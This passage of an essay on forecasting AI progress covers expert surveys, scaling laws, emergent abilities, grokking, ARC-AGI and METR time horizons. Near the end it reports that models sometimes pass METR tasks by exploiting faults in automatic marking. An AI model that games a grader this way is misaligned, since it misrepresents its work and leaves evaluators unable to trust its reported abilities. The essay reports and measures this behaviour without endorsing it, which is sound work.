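The map has had mixed results. Flexible memory still looks like a bottleneck, as GPT-5's gap in long-term memory and Hassabis's list of missing abilities both suggest. But language models became good at grammar and then at mathematics without anyone announcing that the first canary capability had been reached. Researchers have since found mechanisms inside some models that keep track of which property belongs to which object, but only after the models could already write well. A canary capability may therefore develop inside a neural network years before anyone detects it.

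Cremer and Whittlestone admit that a canary, or early warning sign, helps only if it comes some time before the progress it warns of, and that this progress could sometimes follow very rapidly. They also note that a good map of what AI lacks could help people build it faster. They still prefer an imperfect shared map to the private guesses that officials would otherwise rely on, and suggest trying the method and checking its predictions to find out whether it works.

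### How forecasts of particular feats turned out

In the spring of 2016, soon after AlphaGo's win, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would achieve each of 32 feats. The second column gives the year by which the researchers as a group thought machines had an even chance of achieving each feat.

| Feat | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | People were still winning the annual contest after that |
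| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold laundry in 2025, but slowly |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 |
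| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025; the best human score was 90 |

The researchers were roughly right about poker, too optimistic about laundry and *Angry Birds*, and too pessimistic about writing and programming. Their largest error, about 25 years, was on the Putnam. The solutions to the 2024 exam were already public when DeepSeek tested its model, which may have helped the model but probably doesn't explain the whole error. In general, the researchers seem to have overestimated the difficulty of things that only clever people can do and underestimated the difficulty of things that nearly everyone can do.

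*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up survey from late 2019, in which researchers expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. The 2016 answers had implied 2059, but the original analysis of the same answers gave 2049, probably because Grace and colleagues combined them differently. Statistical methods can therefore account for ten years of any such change. Even so, the forecast moved at least 15 years earlier in little more than three years, and the researchers had also become more optimistic about AI assembling LEGO sets and writing hit songs.

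But the researchers surveyed did not bring forward their forecast for human-level AI, which moved from 2058 to 2060. The 49 people who answered both surveys moved theirs from 2062 to 2076, but in such a small group that change could easily be chance. Either the researchers did not think these feats were steps toward AGI, or they never compared their answers to the different questions.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in mathematics over shorter periods. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of hard school competition problems by June 2022. They predicted about 13%, and the score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and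 AI experts gave 8.6%.

The IMO was also one of the few subjects on which Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to make opposing predictions. In 2021 and early 2022, Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which turned out to be the sixth, and neither model solved it.

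Yudkowsky had thought the gold at least twice as likely as Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which is a modest change. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano's view by only about 1.1 to one. They would need many more bets to learn which of them understands AI progress better.

### Moved goalposts and badly placed ones

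Enthusiasts often complain that as soon as a machine does something, people stop calling it intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that this reaction is partly reasonable. When a machine achieves a feat, we learn about both the machine and the feat, and with Deep Blue we mostly learned that chess was easier than it looked.

One way to tell whether sceptics are moving the goalposts is to check when they first objected. Shannon noted in 1950 that people might respond to a good chess machine by redefining thinking, and AI researchers were losing interest in brute-force chess at least six years before Kasparov lost. Specialists had noticed before the match that chess was a badly chosen milestone.

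Go is a less clear case. Two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would achieve each of 32 feats. One was beating the best Go players after practising on no more games than a human professional plays, which the researchers expected around 2034. This goal was new and harder, but it reflected a real difference, since AlphaGo had needed millions of games and Lee perhaps 50,000.

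Conversation is the clearest case of researchers changing a standard as machines approached it. For decades many researchers accepted a version of Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, as a sign of human-level AI. Etzioni still did in 2020. When language models began to pass short versions of the test, most researchers concluded that it was too easy. They may well have been right, because these models could talk fluently about a task and still fail to carry it out. But few had said beforehand that this could happen.

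Christiano did better with the IMO. In 2022 he wrote that a gold medal would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He added that he would change his mind less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. Because he published this three years before the result, others can check whether he changed his estimate as he said he would.

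## Whether new abilities of language models give warning

The people who forecast the Mathematical Olympiad result relied mostly on judgement. Companies can do better when they forecast a language model's average error in predicting text before training it. Predicting from that error what the model will be able to do is much harder.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

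Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, its training data or the computing power they use to train it. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A common version of the formula is

*L* = *a* · *C*^*b* + *c*,

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and *b* is a small negative number. If *b* is −0.05, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured, ten times as much computing reduces the part of the loss above *c* by 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by 29%.

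The loss is an average over every kind of text, so it barely reflects any one skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens. Learning to add would cut that to about zero, but it would lower the overall loss by only 0.000023, which is too little to notice in a total of about 2. A company could therefore forecast the loss perfectly and still not know whether its next model could do arithmetic.

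### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. They collected dozens of apparent examples and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models of 2020 scored close to zero even as computing power increased by several orders of magnitude, until scores rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion parameters. With four- and five-digit sums, the ability appeared only in the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters.

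Insiders can also misread the lack of an ability. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its design might be the reason, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google's later model PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and still read text in only one direction, clearly beat chance. Even with full access to GPT-3, its developers could not tell whether it needed a different design or more of the same training.

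Wei and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability appears could change, because better data or training might produce the ability in a smaller model. A list of the sizes at which abilities first appeared would therefore soon be out of date.

### Twenty symbols, all of them right

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An answer is like the multiplicative system described earlier, with symbols as the parts. If each of its *L* symbols is right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with a probability of about *p* to the power *L*.

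A loss of *l* on a symbol means the model has a probability of *e* to the power −*l* of getting it right. For illustration, the table below applies the scaling formula to answers of 20 symbols, with an assumed loss per symbol that starts at 0.8 and halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size of model | Chance of getting one symbol right | Average number of wrong symbols | Answers entirely right |
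|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11.0 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong symbols falls steadily from the first row, but the last column stays close to zero for three rows and then climbs quickly. The second model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions. If answers had ten symbols instead of twenty, each figure in the last column would move up one row. Short sums therefore become possible in smaller models than long sums do, as happened with GPT-3.

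Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a gradual improvement. They also generated many more questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right, more often than chance would explain.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the cases of emergence Wei had labelled by hand used one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gave a point only if the answer matched the correct text exactly. The other gave a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the correct option most likely, so a tiny change in its probabilities could turn a zero into a one. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a measure that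 used the probabilities themselves, the jumps in its performance disappeared.

The 92% figure is high partly because these two scores are among the most common on BIG-Bench. The experiments with images are better evidence that scoring alone can produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues took small networks that were getting steadily better at reconstructing pictures, counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a cutoff, and got a sudden "ability" that nobody had reported before.

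Their formula is only approximate, as they admit, because errors in different symbols are not independent. The largest GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, which implies a *p* of about 0.93 if we treat each answer as three digits. At that rate it would have got about 70% of five-digit additions right, but it got only about 9%. Its accuracy per digit was lower on longer sums, so a forecast based on short sums would have been far too optimistic.

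### What better scoring leaves unexplained

For some tasks, an all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, and it can rise as abruptly as Wei and colleagues described. If a model answers 8,779 to 4,812 + 3,977, three of the four digits are right, but the answer is no use to someone who needs the correct sum, 8,789. Similarly, a program with one wrong symbol may not run, and an attempt to break into a computer network either succeeds or fails.

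The smoother measure can still give warning of that rise, if someone chooses it in advance and can see the model's probabilities. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM and two other models with claimed emergent abilities, because the public had no access to them. Even with access, Wei and colleagues could not tell from the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks at what size the scores would start to rise. They found only that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance.

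Schaeffer and colleagues also said they were not claiming that language models *cannot* have emergent abilities, and later researchers have found jumps that still appear when performance is scored differently. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions to test models at different points in training. They measured the probability of the correct option as well as the number of correct answers. Both stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

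In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that set the starting point and the order of the data. On tasks such as adding longer numbers than the model had practised on, the results fell into two clusters, roughly models that had learned the method and models that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score. A company that can afford only one very large training run would see only one of the possible results, so even someone who knows the odds may be surprised.

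An average can also hide a trend. Suppose that as models grow they improve on the easy half of a test and get worse on the hard half, perhaps because they learn a rule of thumb that misleads them on hard questions. The total score stays flat until they grow enough to stop relying on the rule, and then it rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking easy and hard questions separately before calling an ability emergent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody can yet say which of the rest reflect a real change in how the model works.

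### A solution forming out of sight

The clearest evidence of what happens before a sudden gain in ability comes from networks far too small for practical use. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks learning arithmetic often memorised their training examples first, failed on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly got nearly all of them right. They called this grokking.

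In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The count starts again at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. If 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, 100 is at about 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7. The two angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7.

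On a single circle, 7 and 8 are so close that the network could easily confuse them, so it used five circles. Each had a different frequency, which is the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to 113. The frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each possible answer, the network in effect added up five cosines, one per circle. If the circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5, because its cosine is 1 on every circle, and the answer one higher gets about −2.

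Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the saved stages of training and measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies. They kept only those frequencies in its output and measured the error on the task. They also removed only those frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on sums it had already seen. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training examples.

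| Epochs | Performance on new sums | Role of the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | poor | none, as the network is memorising |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | still poor | the network relies on them more and more |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | rises suddenly to nearly perfect | they take over as the memorised answers disappear |

For about 8,000 epochs the network was building a general method while its test results hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the method had little visible effect because the memorised answers interfered with it. The training process penalised large internal weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Eventually the network dropped the memorised answers, and the general method began to work.

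This is the best evidence we have that an ability can appear suddenly after a long and measurable build-up. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to follow only because they had already analysed the finished network. Someone who first saw the network at epoch 5,000 would not have known what to measure. Nanda and colleagues also had no critical value for their measures, whereas Fermi's team knew that *k* had to reach 1. They write that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

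The measures do not transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two related measures that need less knowledge of the finished solution, but finds that one works well for addition and the other for multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even for addition, networks can learn different methods under different training settings. Researchers have needed years to understand how networks do this task, which is as simple as adding hours on a clock. A large language model has thousands of skills, and for most of them nobody knows what the finished mechanism looks like.

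### Forecasts from smaller models

A less ambitious approach is to ignore the mechanism and extrapolate a well-chosen score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. Soon after GPT-4's training began, the company forecast the model's final loss very accurately with the formula given earlier. It had fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

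OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. It extrapolated minus the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, rather than the pass rate itself. This measure fell along a smooth curve as computing power increased. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument may explain why this works, since the logarithm of *p* to the power *L* is *L* times the logarithm of *p*, which removes the sudden rise.

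OpenAI recorded its forecasts of GPT-4's performance before training finished. It had divided the test problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs an estimate of each small model's pass rate, so it works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. It can predict how a rare success will become a common one, but not an ability of which the small models show no trace. The report also mentions a test that asked whether a bet had been wise given what the person knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did much better.

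In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) based their forecasts on about a hundred models already published by others, so they did not need a company's own series of small models. Some families of models get more ability out of the same computing power than others, but scores on different standard tests mostly rise and fall together. Ruan and colleagues reduced these scores to a few underlying numbers and fitted an S-shaped curve from those numbers to the score on a harder task. Using only weaker models, they could predict the results of models that had used roughly ten times as much computing power, including on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Most of the results they predicted were already available, which made the task easier than forecasting a model nobody has trained, because researchers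 can adjust a method until it fits known results.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict an ability before it appears. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that this makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and in even smaller ones when more examples are used. By varying the number of examples, they could estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

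Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, Snell and colleagues' method gives a little under a year's warning and OpenAI's gives more than four years'. But the longer warning is for the easier case, in which small models can already do a little of what the large one will do well.

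### How often the forecasts work

These successes may not be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 common tests. In 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. In the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

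The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models and a demanding standard, which counts a jump that follows an S-shaped curve as a failure even if a cleverer method could have predicted it. More worryingly, small changes in the set-up could change the pattern. In one study, scores on a test of everyday knowledge called CommonsenseQA went up and down as models improved. In another they rose steadily, although the models in the two studies shared some training text. One difference was the number of answers the models could choose from. A laboratory that finds a reliable trend can't assume it will hold even if only the presentation of the questions changes.

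Forecasts also become less reliable the further they reach beyond the models they are based on. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less computing power to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve the problems on one benchmark. The predictions were useful when some of those models had at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. When all of them had less, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable. OpenAI's thousandfold forecast therefore looks unusually good, perhaps partly because the company carefully kept its training methods the same at every size.

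Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues that a simple formula can predict test scores directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a trained neural network instead of a formula to extend the curves. Over 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were wrong by an average of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. That is impressive, but a low average error does not rule out a large error on one dangerous ability. A method could miss a jump of 50 points on one task, be wrong by 1.25 points on each of the other 65, and still have an average error of 1.99.

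Small experiments now look more useful for some purposes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found scaling laws in models with as few as four million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. Many researchers had missed these laws because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. No law was visible when Lourie and colleagues tried four combinations of settings at each size, and it became accurate only when they tried 256. Small errors still grow when researchers extend the curve to much larger models, so Lourie and colleagues recommend using small models to learn which designs improve with size, rather than to forecast exact numbers.

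One finding is that language models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This is useful to a company choosing between two designs. It does not help much in recognising AGI early, because it does not show which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached.

New abilities are also hard to predict because they depend on how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped when people told models to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as the models grew. Anyone forecasting from models that answered at once would have missed the jump. Wei and colleagues report that on word problems, working step by step did no better than answering directly until models reached about 100 billion parameters, so trying it early on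 a small model would not have helped either. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this later training, which the original scaling laws do not cover.

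## ARC-AGI and task time horizons as gauges of progress

A company that can forecast its next model's score on a test still has to decide whether the test is relevant to AGI. Two measures are meant to track general intelligence more closely than an ordinary exam does. The ARC-AGI puzzles measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and time horizons measure the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. Some researchers go further and score systems on a percentage scale, with AGI at 100%.

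### Puzzles nobody has practised

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the first ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thought skill at a task was a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill almost without limit by supplying enough practice data or building in their own knowledge. AlphaGo, for example, needed far more games than Lee Sedol ever played. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

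Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public example, green cells form closed loops on a black background, and the rule is to fill the inside of every loop with yellow. Solvers need only very basic knowledge, for instance that an object stays the same object when it moves. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles does not help much. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

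Computers did badly at this for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests. By the end of 2023 the best result was about a third. Language models did even worse. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs but solved only about 5% of the puzzles.

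Then scores rose quickly. The winners of the 2024 contest reached 53.5% with a program that adjusted its own parameters on each puzzle's examples before answering. In December OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76% on a limited budget and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training, which may have helped, although the same puzzles had been online for years without helping earlier models much.

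*ARC-AGI-3* claims that the first version was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint when this kind of reasoning arrived. The claim comes from the benchmark's owners, but it is plausible, and reasoning models later made AI coding tools far more useful during 2025. The benchmark therefore gave several months' notice of an economic change, but hardly any notice of the reasoning itself, because scores stayed low until shortly before a model that could do it existed.

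ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes to solve one. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85%. The Foundation suspects that some of this gain came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. In the Foundation's test, Gemini used the colour numbering from ARC's files, such as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it does not show how much that affected its score.

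For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the Foundation replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and must work out what the actions do and how to win. The score for each level is the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed divided by the number the AI used, squared. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first contributes a fifteenth of the total.

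The best score at release was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In games with five levels, it could have earned this score by finishing the first level as efficiently as a person in one game out of thirteen and completing no levels in the others, which would suggest that it almost never understands a game. It could just as well have finished the first level of every game with three to four times as many actions as a person, which would suggest that it usually starts to understand the game.

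The next models to take the test seemed to make no progress. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Goertzel could cite this as a secret test that showed almost no progress until late, though a system far along in learning these games can still be at an early stage on the way to AGI.

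| Version | Released | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% in 2020 | 88% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% at release | about 85% in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% at release | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the set-up |

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On each turn of one of these games, the model receives a screen and replies with an action, often for hundreds of turns. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over between turns. Another set-up, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the record when it gets too long.

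ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. Using the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, because the model did not have to work out the same things repeatedly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its score at maximum effort without the adapter. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard set-up.

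The people in ARC Prize's tests kept their memories, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with humans. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. Part of what looked like a lack of ability was due to the model not being able to keep its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that Sol did about three times as well when it could, so people who knew only the leaderboard would have underestimated it.

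Extra software can also make a model look more general than it is. In ARC Prize's early tests, researchers who had seen three of the public games wrote software to help Opus 4.6. On one of the other games, the software raised its score from zero to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at zero. ARC Prize therefore keeps results from software written for its games off the official leaderboard. Strands Agents, which offers agent software, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its own program, compared with an official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize has not verified the claim.

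The test's designers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win, but with the adapter Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so the change from failing to playing well is abrupt. People are still cheaper. Astra's adapter run cost an average of about $340 for each of the private set's 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people less than $20. Cost matters when intelligence is defined by efficiency, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

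ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It had said when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true outside them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had already warned, before Astra's result, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. That possibility is a reason to be cautious in interpreting Astra's high score, as it was with the low scores of earlier AIs.

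### Measuring tasks by the hour

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress should measure. Since 2025 the most popular choice has been hours of human work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

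chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *k* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 95% chance of completing a task that takes a person five minutes and about a 33% chance of completing one that takes 40 hours.

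A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, and it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. That success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR pays to do the tasks start with no more background than the AI does, so the comparison is with someone new to the job, such as a freelancer who has never seen the company's code.

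The amount of progress measured can depend on the choice of a 50% success rate. GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. Between the two models, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon hardly moved. An employer who wants to hand over work without checking it might reasonably see little progress. Some of this difference may come from the fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so improvement on the longest tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon.

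### How fast the horizon grows

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a task set enlarged in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the same update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024. In one year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 3.3 hours at the seven-month rate, 7 hours at the 131-day rate and 10 hours at the 110-day rate.

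The blog post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and cannot do so for long once it takes up much of their computing budget. Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The same is true of METR's tasks, so the faster doubling, even if it is real, may be weak evidence of progress on work that is hard to check.

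A tenfold increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, and their horizons have grown at least as fast since. If Fithian is right, the progress of 2025 was more impressive than METR's graph makes it look.

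### Too few long tasks

By 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, and it had few tasks long enough to make these models fail. Its estimates were therefore imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

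Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the automatic marking, and METR has to find these runs and decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes 60% of 8-hour tasks, but a third of those passes are cheats. Its success rate is 60% if METR accepts the cheats and 40% if METR counts them as failures. If the model's success rate falls as slowly with task length as that of Opus 4.6, the first rate implies a horizon of about 16 hours and the second about 4. In June METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust, because they depended heavily on how it scored cheating.

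METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to a researcher's daily work than a self-contained programming problem is.

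Horizons also differ enormously between kinds of work. In a January note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's figures are too high even for computer-based research, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed only 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. The tasks and models differ from METR's, so both results can be correct, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a description of ordinary work.

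### A speed without a finishing line

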